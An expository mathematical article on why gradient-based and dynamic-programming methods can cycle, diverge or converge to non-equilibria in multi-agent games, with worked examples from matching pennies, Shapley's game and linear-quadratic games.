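# Why single-agent optimal-control and optimisation algorithms can fail in competitive multi-agent settings

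## What single-agent methods guarantee, and what a game is

Gradient descent, policy gradient and dynamic programming are standard methods for improving decisions by computer. Gradient descent changes a set of numbers in small steps, each in the direction that most reduces the quantity being minimised. Policy gradient applies the same idea to a policy, the rule by which an agent chooses its actions. Dynamic programming calculates the value of each situation from the values of the situations that can follow it. All three have been proved to reach some kind of solution, but the proofs assume one decision-maker, or a team with one objective.

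Engineers also run these algorithms where that assumption is false. Poker programs learn by playing other programs that are also learning, and a seller's pricing software adjusts to a rival's. A generative adversarial network trains one neural network to produce images and a second to distinguish them from real ones. In each case, every learner, meaning a decision-maker that repeatedly adjusts its strategy to improve its own objective, changes the problem the others have to solve. The single-agent proofs then no longer apply, and the algorithms sometimes fail. To understand why, we need to find the step in those proofs that uses the assumption.

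### Guarantees for one learner

Take a cost f that depends on parameters θ, and suppose that its gradient ∇f changes by at most L times the distance moved. A gradient step of size α then satisfies the descent inequality:

f(θ − α∇f(θ)) ≤ f(θ) − α(1 − αL/2)‖∇f(θ)‖²

For any α below 2/L the bracket is positive, so every step lowers the cost unless the gradient is already zero. With α = 1/L, each step lowers it by at least ‖∇f(θ)‖²/2L. If the starting cost is Δ above the lowest possible cost, the total decrease cannot exceed Δ. Each step lowers the cost by at least ε²/2L while the gradient is longer than ε, so the method reaches a gradient of length ε or less within about 2LΔ/ε² steps. The number of parameters does not appear in this bound. *Lower Bounds for Finding Stationary Points I* (Carmon, Duchi and colleagues, 2017) proves that no algorithm can improve on this dependence on ε for functions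 of this kind, even with randomness and higher derivatives. Its hard examples require many dimensions. *On the complexity of finding stationary points of smooth functions* (2022) extends the result to a single variable for deterministic methods that use only first-order information.

The method finds a stationary point, where no small move lowers the cost to first order. This point can be a poor local minimum or a saddle. Carmon and colleagues point out that finding the global minimum of an arbitrary smooth function can take a number of queries exponential in the number of parameters. Still, gradient descent with a small enough step converges to a stationary point from any start under the usual conditions, which Letcher (2020) gives in *On the Impossibility of Global Convergence in Multi-Loss Optimization*. These are that the cost grows without limit far from the origin and that its stationary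 points are isolated.

For some problems the guarantee is much stronger. In the linear-quadratic regulator, a textbook problem of control theory, a controller steers a system whose state x moves to Ax + Bu under the control u, and pays a cost quadratic in x and u at every step. The best controller is linear, u = −Kx, so the search is over the matrix K. The cost C(K) is not convex in general. Fazel, Ge and colleagues (2018), in *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods for the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, exhibit two controllers with finite cost whose midpoint has infinite cost, because it fails to keep the system stable. They prove that policy gradient reaches the optimal controller K* anyway. The key step is a property called gradient domination:

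C(K) − C(K*) ≤ λ‖∇C(K)‖²

for some constant λ. A small gradient therefore certifies a nearly optimal cost, and a bad stationary point cannot exist. The theorem has two conditions: the first controller must already stabilise the system, and the random starting states must vary in every direction. The number of steps then grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε, and a version of the theorem covers a learner that has to estimate gradients from simulated runs.

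Dynamic programming rests on a different argument. In a Markov decision process, an agent observes a state, picks an action, collects a reward and moves to a random next state, whose probabilities depend only on the current state and action. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by a discount factor γ below 1. Value iteration starts from any guess V of the states' values and repeatedly replaces each state's value with the largest expected value of reward + γV(next state) over all actions. If this update is applied to two different guesses, the largest difference between them shrinks to at most γ times its previous size. Therefore only one V is left unchanged by the update, and value iteration converges to it geometrically from any starting guess. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) gives the example of a three-cell corridor with a reward of 1 for entering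 the last cell, steps that succeed with probability 0.8, and γ = 0.9. The middle cell's value solves V = 0.8 + 0.18V, which gives 0.976. Starting from zero, the first three sweeps of value iteration give 0.8, 0.944 and 0.970 for that cell.

All of these proofs assume that the problem stays fixed while the algorithm runs, with the same f, A and B, rewards and transition probabilities. They also require a number that improves at every step, called a Lyapunov function. For the gradient methods it is the cost, and for value iteration it is the distance to the true values. This rules out cycles, because a path that returned to its starting point would have to end with a lower cost than it began with. If every move improves a bounded objective by some minimum amount, the objective's current value also limits the number of moves left, according to a lecture in MIT's *Topics in Multiagent Learning*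 (2023).

### Teams with one objective

When several players share a single cost f, gradient descent can still lower it at every step. Each player's gradient in its own parameters is one block of the full gradient of f, so when every player takes a gradient step, the joint update is ordinary gradient descent on f. The descent inequality still holds, provided the step size is small enough for the smoothness constant L of f over all the parameters together.

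The team can still stop in a bad place. Garrido-Merchán illustrates this with a penalty game, in which both players receive the number in the chosen cell:

| | Second player: A | Second player: B | Second player: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First player: A | 10 | −20 | 0 |
| First player: B | −20 | 6 | 0 |
| First player: C | 0 | 0 | 4 |

A planner in charge of both players picks A for each and earns 10. When the players learn separately, each starts with a partner who is choosing at random. Against that partner, A earns −3.33 on average, B −4.67 and C 1.33, so both learners move towards C. There they earn 4, and neither can do better by changing alone.

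### Games

A game consists of players, a set of strategies for each, and a payoff for each that depends on what everyone chooses. In matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin. The matcher wins a penny from the mismatcher if the sides agree and loses one if they differ. The matcher's payoff comes first in each cell:

| | Mismatcher: Heads | Mismatcher: Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Matcher: Heads | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
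| Matcher: Tails | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

This is a zero-sum game, meaning that one player's gain is the other's loss. In a general-sum game, the payoffs may be related in any way. The best-known example is the prisoner's dilemma, where two cooperators earn 3 each, two defectors earn 1 each, and a lone defector earns 5 while the cooperator gets nothing.

A best response is the strategy that is best for one player when the others' strategies are held fixed. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which each is a best response to the rest, so no player gains by changing its own alone. Matching pennies has no equilibrium in fixed choices, because the loser in every cell would rather switch and play cycles through all four cells, so the players have to randomise. If the matcher shows Heads with probability p and the mismatcher with probability q, the matcher's expected payoff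 is (2p − 1)(2q − 1). At p = q = ½ neither player can gain by changing its probability, and this is the only equilibrium. John Nash proved in 1950 that every finite game has at least one equilibrium if players may randomise. The opening lecture of MIT's *Topics in Multiagent Learning* (2024) suggests thinking of an equilibrium as the multi-agent counterpart of a local optimum, and typically as a necessary condition for a solution. An equilibrium can still be a poor outcome, as the example of the team stuck at 4 shows.

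A Markov game, also called a stochastic game, models interactions between several players that last more than one move. At each step, all the players observe the state and act at once. The next state and each player's reward depend on everyone's actions. With only one player, a Markov game is an ordinary Markov decision process.

In gradient play, all players simultaneously take gradient steps on their own objectives with respect to their own parameters. In a two-player zero-sum game the usual name is gradient descent-ascent. Matching pennies is enough to show what happens to the descent inequality. The matcher moves p in proportion to 2(2q − 1), and the mismatcher moves q in proportion to −2(2p − 1). After one small step of size α, away from the limits 0 and 1, the matcher's payoff has changed, to first order, by

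4α[(2q − 1)² − (2p − 1)²]

The first square comes from the matcher's own step and is never negative, as in the single-agent case. The second comes from the opponent's step. Whenever p is farther from ½ than q is, the matcher's payoff falls, even though the matcher has moved in the right direction. Neither player's payoff always improves, so neither can measure progress, and the pair circles the equilibrium instead of approaching it. Letcher cites the lack of a suitable measure of progress as one of the main obstacles to convergence proofs with several losses. Some games with differing payoffs have a shared function, called a potential, that can serve as this measure, but matching pennies does not.

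Without a common objective to plot, researchers need other measures, such as regret and exploitability. Regret is how much better a player would have done with the best fixed strategy in hindsight. If the matcher shows Heads for 100 rounds and the mismatcher shows Tails in 60 of them, the matcher loses 20 pennies overall. Showing Tails every round would have won 20, so the regret is 40. Exploitability is how much a worst-case opponent can win against a strategy. For a matcher who shows Heads with probability p, it is |2p − 1| pennies per round, which is zero at the equilibrium, p = 1/2, and one penny if the matcher always shows the same side.

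A guarantee about the average of the strategies held over a run (the average iterate) does not help an engineer who saves only the final strategy (the last iterate). Garrido-Merchán simulates matching pennies under fictitious play, in which each player best-responds to the frequencies of the other's past choices. After 20,000 rounds, both players had shown Heads 50.25% of the time, so the average iterate had an exploitability of 0.005. But the last iterate was still pure Heads or pure Tails, with an exploitability of 1.

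### Other learners as part of the environment

Each player in a game can run a single-agent algorithm that treats the other players as part of its environment. This is correct if the others don't change their policies. Garrido-Merchán proves that a player in a Markov game whose opponents hold fixed policies (ones that depend only on the state) faces an ordinary Markov decision process, and that an optimal policy for that process is a best response. The rewards and transition probabilities of the process are averages over the opponents' choices.

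The same holds for controllers. *Policy-Gradient Algorithms Have No Guarantees of Convergence in Linear Quadratic Games* (Mazumdar, Ratliff and colleagues, 2019) considers several controllers that steer one linear system. Suppose there are two, and the second uses u₂ = −K₂x with K₂ fixed. The first then faces a linear-quadratic regulator problem in which A − B₂K₂ replaces A, and the theorem of Fazel and colleagues applies. But when the second controller updates K₂, that matrix changes, which changes the cost function the first is trying to minimise by gradient descent.

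In matching pennies, a matcher who always shows Heads earns an average of 0.2 a round against a mismatcher who shows Heads 60% of the time. If the mismatcher drops to 40%, the same strategy loses an average of 0.2 a round. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) states that a player's expected return can change while its own policy stays the same, and that this invalidates the convergence guarantees of single-agent reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017) treats this non-stationarity, or "moving target problem", as the distinguishing feature of multi-agent learning. The rules of the game need not change for this to happen. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel, 2026) gives the example of rock-paper-scissors, where Paper is the right answer to an opponent who always plays Rock, but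 only until the opponent learns to play something else.

This argument does not fully explain failure, though. It shows that an assumption of the theorem fails, but the conclusion may still hold. In the prisoner's dilemma, defection gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does (5 rather than 3 if the other cooperates, 1 rather than 0 if the other defects). Two learners can therefore change their strategies without changing each other's best action, and both can find it. So a changing environment does not necessarily make a learner fail. How the environment changes depends on the payoffs, which is why the structure of the game matters.

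### Four meanings of failure

Those two defectors converge to an equilibrium and earn 1 each, when they could have earned 3 each. Whether the algorithm has failed depends on what it was meant to achieve, and the literature uses "failure" in four distinct senses.

One kind of failure is non-convergence, where the strategies cycle, wander or diverge to infinity. For example, the last iterate of gradient play does not converge in matching pennies. The average of the strategies over time may still converge.

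Learners can also converge to a point that is not an equilibrium. In an example from the 2023 MIT lecture, two players pick numbers x and y between −1 and 1, and the second pays the first (x − y)², so the first wants the numbers far apart and the second wants them close together. Under gradient play with equal steps, both move in the direction of x − y at the same speed. If x starts out larger, both increase until x reaches 1 and y catches up. Both gradients are then zero and play stops. The first player earns nothing there, though switching to −1 would earn 4. This game has no equilibrium in fixed choices, so no algorithm could find one, but Mazumdar and colleagues note that gradient play can converge to non-equilibria in general-sum games more widely.

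Convergence can also be too slow to be useful. A single learner needs about 2LΔ/ε² steps to find a stationary point, however many parameters it has. The same lecture reports that in a smooth two-player zero-sum game whose payoffs are not concave in each player's own strategy, finding even an approximate local equilibrium can take a number of queries exponential in the number of parameters or in 1/ε.

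Finally, learners may converge quickly to an equilibrium that is bad for them or for others. The team that settles for 4 and the two defectors all do worse than they could, and pricing programs that learn to keep prices above the competitive level harm their customers. A better optimiser would not help the defectors, because each is already playing its best response. They would need a different game, such as a repeated one in which a player can base its next move on the other's last one.

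## Gradient descent in two-player games small enough to solve by hand

In matching pennies, let x and y be the mismatcher's and the matcher's probabilities of Heads, each minus ½. The matcher's payoff is then 4xy. Dropping the factor 4 and the limits on the probabilities leaves a simpler game, f(x, y) = xy, in which the mismatcher chooses x to minimise f and the matcher chooses y to maximise it. The only equilibrium is the origin.

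### Circling in the game xy

The derivative of xy with respect to x is y, and with respect to y it is x. One simultaneous step of size η therefore gives

new x = x − ηy, new y = y + ηx

When we square both and add them, the cross terms cancel:

(new x)² + (new y)² = (1 + η²)(x² + y²)

Every step multiplies the squared distance from the equilibrium by 1 + η², wherever the players are. With η = 0.1 and a start at (1, 0), the players move to (1, 0.1) and then to (0.99, 0.2). After 100 steps they are 1.64 times as far from the equilibrium as when they started. Each step also rotates them about 5.7 degrees around the equilibrium, so a full circuit takes about 63 steps and leaves them 37% farther away.

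As the step size shrinks to zero, the updates approach continuous-time dynamics in which x changes at rate −y and y changes at rate x. The squared distance from the origin, x² + y², then changes at rate −2xy + 2xy = 0, so the players move around a circle forever.

The outcome also depends on whether the players update simultaneously or in turn. If y updates after x, using x's new value, the quantity x² + y² − ηxy stays constant, so for η below 2 the players stay on an ellipse. *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) proves that simultaneous steps diverge geometrically in this game, while alternating steps stay bounded without converging. The average of the alternating iterates approaches the equilibrium, but the average of the simultaneous ones diverges. *Near-optimal Local Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent for Minimax Optimization*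 (2021) reports that simultaneous steps also diverge when x and y are lists of parameters joined by a matrix, for every positive constant step size. Extragradient steps, which correct each move using a second gradient, and optimistic steps, which use a stored past gradient, both converge here.

### The game Jacobian

A matrix of derivatives, the game Jacobian J, determines whether gradient play approaches a stationary point. To build it, write each player's objective as a cost to be minimised and stack the players' gradients, each in that player's own parameters, into one list ξ. Then differentiate every entry of ξ with respect to every parameter. In the game xy the costs are xy and −xy, so ξ = (y, −x) and, written row by row,

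J = [[0, 1], [−1, 0]]

Near a stationary point, a gradient step multiplies the players' displacement from it by I − ηJ, where I is the identity matrix. Each eigenvalue λ of J contributes a factor 1 − ηλ. Chasnov, Ratliff and colleagues (2019), in *Convergence Analysis of Gradient-Based Learning with Non-Uniform Learning Rates*, use the resulting test: play settles locally if |1 − ηλ| is below 1 for every eigenvalue. For a complex eigenvalue λ = a + bi, where b measures rotation, the test becomes

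η < 2a/(a² + b²)

A step size can satisfy the convergence condition only if a, the real part of the eigenvalue, is positive, and then any small enough step does. The eigenvalues for xy are i and −i, so a = 0 and gradient play fails to converge at every step size.

With a single learner, J is the matrix of second derivatives of one cost. It is symmetric because the order of differentiation doesn't matter. A symmetric matrix has only real eigenvalues, so rotation is impossible. In a game, the top-right entry of J is the rate at which x's gradient changes with y, and the bottom-left entry is the rate at which y's gradient changes with x. These entries come from two different cost functions and need not be equal, so J can have complex eigenvalues.

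### Convergence to the maximum of one's own cost

Now take a game in which gradient play does converge:

f(x, y) = −x²/2 + 2xy − 3y²/2

Again x minimises and y maximises. The stacked gradient is (−x + 2y, −2x + 3y), so J = [[−1, 2], [−2, 3]]. Its eigenvalues sum to 2 and multiply to 1, so both equal 1. The iteration therefore converges to the origin for any positive step size below 2. With η = 0.1 and a start at (1, 0), x first rises to about 1.25, and after 100 steps x and y are both within 0.001 of zero.

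When x = 0, y's payoff is −3y²/2, so y = 0 is the best choice for y. But when y = 0, x's cost is −x²/2, which is highest at x = 0, so x could lower its cost by moving in either direction. Player x has reached this maximum by following its own gradient downhill. Chasnov and colleagues point out that this can happen in games because the players' costs are coupled.

The other player's reactions keep x near zero. If y stayed at 0, each step would take x 10% further from zero. But as x moves, y moves towards its best response, 2x/3. Once y is there, x's gradient is −x + 4x/3 = x/3, and a descent step takes x back towards zero. In a different game, where x had to commit first and y then gave its best response, x's cost would be x²/6 and zero would be the right choice. Not every attracting point can be justified this way. *Gradient Descent-Ascent Provably Converges to Strict Local Minmax Equilibria*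 (2020) constructs a game with an attracting point that is neither a Nash equilibrium nor an equilibrium of the version in which one player leads.

The example has no Nash equilibrium for any algorithm to find, because x's cost falls without limit as x moves away from the origin. Gradient play does not reveal this, because the gradients vanish and the strategies stop changing, just as they would at a solution. The argument uses only the second derivatives at the origin, so the origin would still attract nearby starting points if f had extra terms that matter only far away, even terms that create a true equilibrium there.

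### What each part of the Jacobian does

Balduzzi, Racanière and colleagues (2018), in *The Mechanics of n-Player Differentiable Games*, explain such behaviour by splitting the Jacobian in two:

J = S + A, with S = (J + Jᵀ)/2 and A = (J − Jᵀ)/2

Here Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns swapped. S is symmetric, and A is antisymmetric, meaning that swapping its rows and columns reverses the sign of every entry. Every Jacobian splits into a symmetric part and an antisymmetric part in exactly one way.

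If A is zero everywhere, the game is a potential game. ξ is then the gradient of a single function, so gradient play is ordinary gradient descent on that function and the descent inequality holds again. If S is zero everywhere, the game is what Balduzzi and colleagues call a Hamiltonian game, after the function that gives the total energy in classical mechanics. In continuous time, gradient play in such a game conserves ½‖ξ‖², because the rate of change of this quantity is −ξᵀAᵀξ, which is zero for any antisymmetric A. In the game xy, the conserved quantity is (x² + y²)/2, so the players stay on a circle.

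Most games have both a symmetric part S and an antisymmetric part A. In the second example S = [[−1, 0], [0, 3]] and A = [[0, 2], [−2, 0]]. On its own, S would drive x away from zero and pull y towards it. The rotation from A turns displacement in x into displacement in y, where the stronger pull reduces it. If we replace the coupling 2xy by bxy, the eigenvalues of J become 1 ± √(4 − b²). With b = 0 they are −1 and 3, and x moves away from zero. The origin starts to attract the players when b passes √3 (about 1.73), and they spiral into it when b is above 2. Rotation therefore causes the false convergence in this game, although in the game xy it prevents convergence to a real equilibrium.

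Rotation and zero-sum payoffs often go together, but they are different properties. In *Differentiable Game Mechanics*, Letcher, Balduzzi and colleagues (2019) give the example of a player x who minimises x² + y² against a player y who minimises −(x² + y²). The game is zero-sum, yet its Jacobian is symmetric and x² − y² is a potential for it. They also note that any game becomes zero-sum if we add a player whose loss is minus the sum of the others' losses. We can therefore infer little about how learning will go from the fact that a many-player game is zero-sum. They also use A to build a corrected step, called symplectic gradient adjustment.

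### Shapley's game

Averaging rescues some learning rules. In two-player zero-sum games such as matching pennies, fictitious play (best-responding to the other's past frequencies) reaches an equilibrium in its averages, even if the current choices keep changing. In 1964 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, in *Some Topics in Two-Person Games*, showed that this does not extend to general-sum games. A version of the example with payoffs of 0 and 1 looks like this, with the row player's payoff first:

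| | Column: A | Column: B | Column: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row: A | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Row: B | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Row: C | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |

The row player wants to match the column player's letter, and the column player wants to be one letter ahead of the row player, with A following C. In the only equilibrium, both players choose each letter a third of the time. At (A, A), the column player prefers to switch to B. At (A, B), the row player also prefers to switch to B, and then the column player prefers C. These switches cycle through six cells and return to (A, A).

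Under fictitious play, each player switches only when the other's past counts justify it, and the waits between switches get longer. Suppose the row player has just returned to A. The column player has then played A and C equally often, and B less often by the length of the last stay at (C, C). The stay at (A, A) adds more As, so when the column player moves on to B, it must make up both amounts before the row player will follow. The stay at (A, B) therefore lasts as long as the last stays at (C, C) and (A, A) combined. Apart from rounding and ties, the same rule holds for every cell and gives runs such as 2, 3, 4, 6, 9, 13, 19 and 28 rounds. Each run is about 1.47 times as long as the one before, and each lap takes almost ten times as long as the last.

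This growth keeps each letter's share of a player's past choices from settling at a third. When a run ends, it makes up about 32% of all the rounds played so far, however long the game has lasted, so the shares keep swinging between about 13% and 59%. In matching pennies, the cycle has only four cells and, in continuous time, every lap takes equally long, so each new lap changes the average less. *On the Convergence of Fictitious Play* shows more generally that, except in special cases, fictitious play cannot converge cyclically to an equilibrium in which both players mix more than two choices.

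The exact payoffs are not essential. Shapley preferred results that depend on their order rather than their size. Fictitious play can also fail without a strong conflict of interest. Foster and Young found in *On the Nonconvergence of Fictitious Play in Coordination Games* that it fails in some games where the players want to coordinate.

Gradient play on the probabilities also fails in Shapley's game. At the equilibrium, the eigenvalues of J are ½ ± 0.87i and −½ ± 0.87i, and the pair with negative real parts drives the players outwards. In general, a player's expected payoff is linear in its own probabilities, so the diagonal entries of J are zero and its eigenvalues sum to zero. If some eigenvalues have positive real parts, others must have negative ones. Plain gradient play in continuous time can therefore at best circle an equilibrium where every player mixes all of its choices.

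Cycling can still give players higher payoffs than the equilibrium. In each cell of Shapley's cycle, one player gets 1 and the other gets 0, so their payoffs total 1 a round, compared with 2/3 at the equilibrium. J. S. Jordan's three-player game has a similar six-cell cycle, and its payoffs can be much higher than those at the equilibrium, according to the survey of earlier work in *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* (Biggar and Papadimitriou, 2026).

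They ask which cycles are stable, meaning that play returns to them after a small disturbance. To test a proposed cycle of cells, they write down a matrix for each switch that converts the payoffs each strategy has accumulated at that switch into those at the next, and they multiply the matrices around one lap. The cycle is stable if the product has a real eigenvalue larger in size than all the others, and if the corresponding eigenvector makes each cell in turn the players' best choice for a positive length of time. In the 0–1 version of Shapley's game this eigenvalue is about 9.9, so each lap takes about 9.9 times as long as the one before. In matching pennies the largest eigenvalues all have size 1, so a disturbance moves the players to a neighbouring orbit.

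The test runs in polynomial time in the size of the game and the length of the cycle. It also gives the same answer for fictitious play in continuous time and for the replicator dynamic, a smoother rule that gradually shifts probability towards strategies that pay better than average. As a shortcut, Biggar and Papadimitriou draw an arrow from each cell to every cell that a single player would prefer to switch to, and prove that a cycle is stable if no arrows lead out of it. Shapley's cycle meets this condition when the payoffs contain no ties. It is still an open question how hard it is to find a stable cycle in a given game, or to tell whether one exists. The results also have little bearing on learning that never repeats.

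### Which equilibria attract, and which attractors are equilibria

Gradient descent can fail near a stationary point in two ways. The point may attract the players without being an equilibrium, or it may be an equilibrium that repels them. *On Gradient-Based Learning in Continuous Games* (Mazumdar, Ratliff and Sastry, 2018) establishes whether each failure can occur in three classes of games. Its results concern local Nash equilibria, where no player gains by making a small change alone, and apply when the cost to each player curves strictly upwards in that player's own parameters.

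| Class of game | Does every such equilibrium attract gradient play? | Is every attracting point such an equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|
| Potential | No | Yes |
| Two-player zero-sum | Yes | No |
| General-sum | No | No |

The game xy falls outside the second row because each player's cost is linear in that player's own variable. The example with x at its own maximum is the reason for the "No" in that row.

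Gradient descent can move players away from an equilibrium. Suppose two players, one choosing x and the other y, share the cost x²/2 + 2xy + y²/2. If one stays at zero, the other does best to stay there too, so the origin is an equilibrium. The Jacobian of their gradients is [[1, 2], [2, 1]], with eigenvalues 3 and −1. With step size η = 0.1, a displacement along the line x = y shrinks by 30% at each step, but one along x = −y grows by 10%. Only players who start on the line x = y converge to the origin, and a random start misses that line with probability 1 because a line has no area.

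Mazumdar and colleagues prove the general version of this. If the size of J is at most L everywhere and every player's step size is below 1/L, gradient play converges to a strict saddle only from a set of starting points with zero volume. A strict saddle is a stationary point that attracts in some directions and repels in others. The bound on step sizes makes each step a smooth, reversible map. Near the saddle, the points that converge to it lie on a surface with zero volume, and tracing that surface backwards through the steps keeps its volume at zero. A similar theorem covers players who estimate their gradients from noisy data and shrink their steps over time.

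Whether avoiding an equilibrium matters depends on the game. The two players with a shared cost are not harmed by leaving the origin, because their cost falls as they move away. In general-sum games, the players may not share a cost, and the equilibrium they avoid may be the only one.

Gradient play can also cycle or move chaotically. If each player controls one number, any smooth rule for how the numbers move is continuous gradient play in some game. Each player's cost in that game is the integral of their part of the rule with respect to their own number, with the sign reversed. Mazumdar and colleagues mention that the Van der Pol oscillator, which settles into a cycle, is gradient play in a two-player game, and that the Lorenz system, a standard example of chaos, is gradient play in a three-player game.

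### Attractors that contain no stationary point

Extragradient steps fix the game xy, so it is natural to hope that they fix similar games. Hsieh, Mertikopoulos and Cevher (2020), in *The Limits of Min-Max Optimization Algorithms*, tested that hope by adding a small term:

Φ(x, y) = xy + ε(y²/2 − y⁴/4)

Player x minimises Φ, y maximises it, and ε is a small positive number. The only stationary point is the origin. In continuous time, half the squared distance from the origin changes at rate ε(y² − y⁴). On a circle of radius r, the average of y² is r²/2 and the average of y⁴ is 3r⁴/8. These are equal when r² = 4/3, which gives a radius of about 1.15. The players drift outwards inside that radius and inwards outside it, so they end up on a cycle close to this circle. The cycle contains no stationary point, so play never stops.

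Hsieh and colleagues call such a set a spurious attractor. They prove that it traps a family of methods that includes gradient descent-ascent, extragradient and optimistic steps, and the versions in which players take turns. As their steps shrink, these methods all approach the same continuous-time motion, because the corrections that distinguish them shrink too. If the players start near an attractor of that motion and take small enough steps, they converge to it with probability as close to 1 as desired. The corrections matter in xy only because its circles neither attract nor repel, so a tiny push inwards or outwards determines whether the players spiral in or out. xy is therefore a poor test of a new algorithm, since an arbitrarily small change to the game can remove the advantage the algorithm shows there.

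Hsieh and colleagues' second example has a stationary point near (0.08, 0.41) that attracts nearby trajectories. A repelling cycle surrounds it, and most trajectories end on a second, attracting cycle farther out. The point is a non-equilibrium attractor, like the origin in the earlier example. It is not a local Nash equilibrium because y's payoff curves upwards there, with a second derivative of about 0.37, so y could gain by moving either way. Hsieh and colleagues nevertheless treat it as the solution that the algorithms miss.

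In simulations on both games, constant step sizes and Adam, the adaptive method common in neural network training, failed too. Averaging the strategies over a run could make play halt at a point that was not stationary. The researchers describe it as an open question whether cycles of this kind occur when people train large generative adversarial networks.

### Why smaller steps do not help

When single-agent training diverges, an engineer would normally reduce the step size. This works because, by the descent inequality, any step size below 2/L lowers the cost. In a game, smaller steps make the players follow the continuous-time motion more closely. That removes errors caused by the step size, but it cannot help if the continuous-time motion itself leads to the wrong place.

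In xy, cutting η from 0.1 to 0.01 reduces the outward drift from 37% to about 3% a lap, with each lap then taking about 628 steps, but the drift never reverses. Shrinking the steps over time does not guarantee that the players reach the equilibrium either. If step number k has size 1/k, the squared distance from the equilibrium is eventually multiplied by the product of all the factors 1 + 1/k², which is about 3.68. The players approach a circle 1.92 times as wide as the one they started on and keep moving round it, ever more slowly.

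Smaller steps help if the game has some damping. For example, if J = [[0.01, 1], [−1, 0.01]], the eigenvalues are 0.01 ± i and gradient play converges for any η below about 0.02. A single learner with eigenvalues of about the same size could use steps up to 2. Even at the best step size, gradient play takes about 14,000 steps to halve the distance to the equilibrium. Balduzzi and colleagues list this slowness as a separate problem from cycling and the lack of a single objective to track progress.

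For the other failures, a smaller step makes the bad outcome more certain. The point where x is at its own maximum is an attractor for every step size η below 2. The theorem on avoided equilibria applies to every step size below 1/L, and convergence to a spurious attractor is guaranteed only for small steps.

Changing the ratio of the two players' step sizes, however, changes the eigenvalues. In the game −x²/2 + 2xy − 3y²/2, the origin stops attracting if y learns less than a third as fast as x. *Gradient Descent-Ascent Provably Converges to Strict Local Minmax Equilibria* proves that a finite ratio can remove some non-equilibrium attractors in this way. Changing the ratio does not make the origin attracting in the game xy, because the eigenvalues stay imaginary at every ratio. *On Finding Local Nash Equilibria (and Only Local Nash Equilibria)* (2019) gives a game in which players who learn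 at very different speeds still converge to a point that is not an equilibrium. In a game with two equilibria, Chasnov and colleagues found that making one player learn ten times as fast as the other could change which equilibrium the pair reached from the same start, and that the slower learner tended to get the better outcome.

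## Policy gradient when several controllers steer one linear system

Linear-quadratic (LQ) games are a fairer test than the small games above, which were chosen to show particular failures. With one controller, policy gradient provably solves the linear-quadratic regulator, even though the cost is not convex. An LQ game keeps the linear system and quadratic costs but has several controllers, each with its own cost. If policy gradient fails there, the cause must be the other controllers, because each controller's problem is solvable when the others keep their policies fixed.

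### The model

At time t the system has a state z(t), a list of numbers such as positions and speeds. Each of N controllers observes the state and applies a control u_i(t). The state then moves to

z(t+1) = Az(t) + B₁u₁(t) + … + B_N u_N(t)

Controller i uses a linear policy u_i = −K_i z and tries to minimise

f_i = E Σ_t [z(t)ᵀQ_i z(t) + u_i(t)ᵀR_i u_i(t)]

where E is the average over random starting states and the sum runs over all future times. Q_i sets the price of each deviation from zero, and R_i sets the price of the controller's own effort. Both matrices are positive definite, so no deviation or effort is free. The controllers affect one another only through the shared state.

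With all policies fixed, each step multiplies the state by Ā = A − ΣB_j K_j. The state decays to zero, and the costs are finite, if every eigenvalue of Ā has modulus below 1. Mazumdar and colleagues' 2019 paper on LQ games gives this condition with real parts instead of moduli. That version is too weak, because eigenvalues of 0.9 ± 0.9i satisfy it even though their modulus is 1.27, which would make the state grow by 27% a step.

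From state z, controller i's future cost is zᵀP_i z, where P_i solves

P_i = Q_i + K_iᵀR_i K_i + ĀᵀP_i Ā

The gradient of its cost is

∇_i f_i = 2(R_i K_i − B_iᵀP_i Ā)Σ

Here Σ is the average of zzᵀ summed over time, which measures how far the state moves in each direction. At a Nash equilibrium the bracket is zero for every controller. These conditions and the equations for the P_i form the coupled Riccati equations. A single controller has one Riccati equation to solve, but with several controllers the equations have to be solved together because Ā contains every controller's policy.

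In policy gradient, each controller i repeatedly subtracts a small multiple of ∇_i f_i from K_i. This is gradient play with the entries of the K_i as parameters. The eigenvalues of the game Jacobian therefore determine whether the policies settle, while those of Ā determine whether the system settles under fixed policies.

### Every stationary point is an equilibrium

In general games, gradient play can stop at a point where a player's own cost is at a maximum. Mazumdar and colleagues prove that this cannot happen in an LQ game. If all the gradients are zero and the starting states vary in every direction, so that Σ is invertible, then each bracket must be zero. With the other policies fixed, controller i faces an ordinary regulator problem, and the theorem of Fazel and colleagues implies that a stabilising policy with zero gradient is optimal. Every controller is therefore playing a best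 response.

This removes one kind of failure, but the controllers may still never reach the equilibrium. A game with a single state variable is enough to show why. Let

z(t+1) = 2.5z(t) + u₁(t) + u₂(t)

and let each controller pay ½z² + u_i² per step, starting from z = 1 or −1. With policies u_i = −k_i z, the state shrinks by the factor c = 2.5 − k₁ − k₂, and controller i pays

f_i = (½ + k_i²)/(1 − c²)

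At k₁ = k₂ = 1, c = ½, each controller has a cost of 2, and both gradients are zero, so this is an equilibrium. The game Jacobian there is [[8, 8.89], [8.89, 8]], with eigenvalues 16.89 and −0.89. If both controllers raise their gains k_i by the same amount, gradient play brings them back to the equilibrium, but any difference between the gains grows.

This happens because each controller can leave some of the control effort to the other. If one lowers its gain by 0.09, the other's best response is to raise its own by about 0.10, and the first's best response is then to lower its gain by 0.11 in total. With a step size of 0.01, the difference between the gains doubles about every 78 updates. If k₁ starts slightly larger, the gains end up near 1.83 and 0.27, where the first controller's cost is 4.57 and the second's is 0.68. That point is also an equilibrium; LQ games can have several.

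### The 2019 counterexample

In larger games, controllers that leave an equilibrium may not converge to another. Mazumdar and colleagues study equilibria where some eigenvalues of the game Jacobian have negative real parts and the rest have positive ones. They prove that policy gradient with small enough steps converges to such an equilibrium from only a zero-volume set of nearby starting policies. If the starting policies are chosen at random, however close to the equilibrium, policy gradient will fail to converge to it with probability 1.

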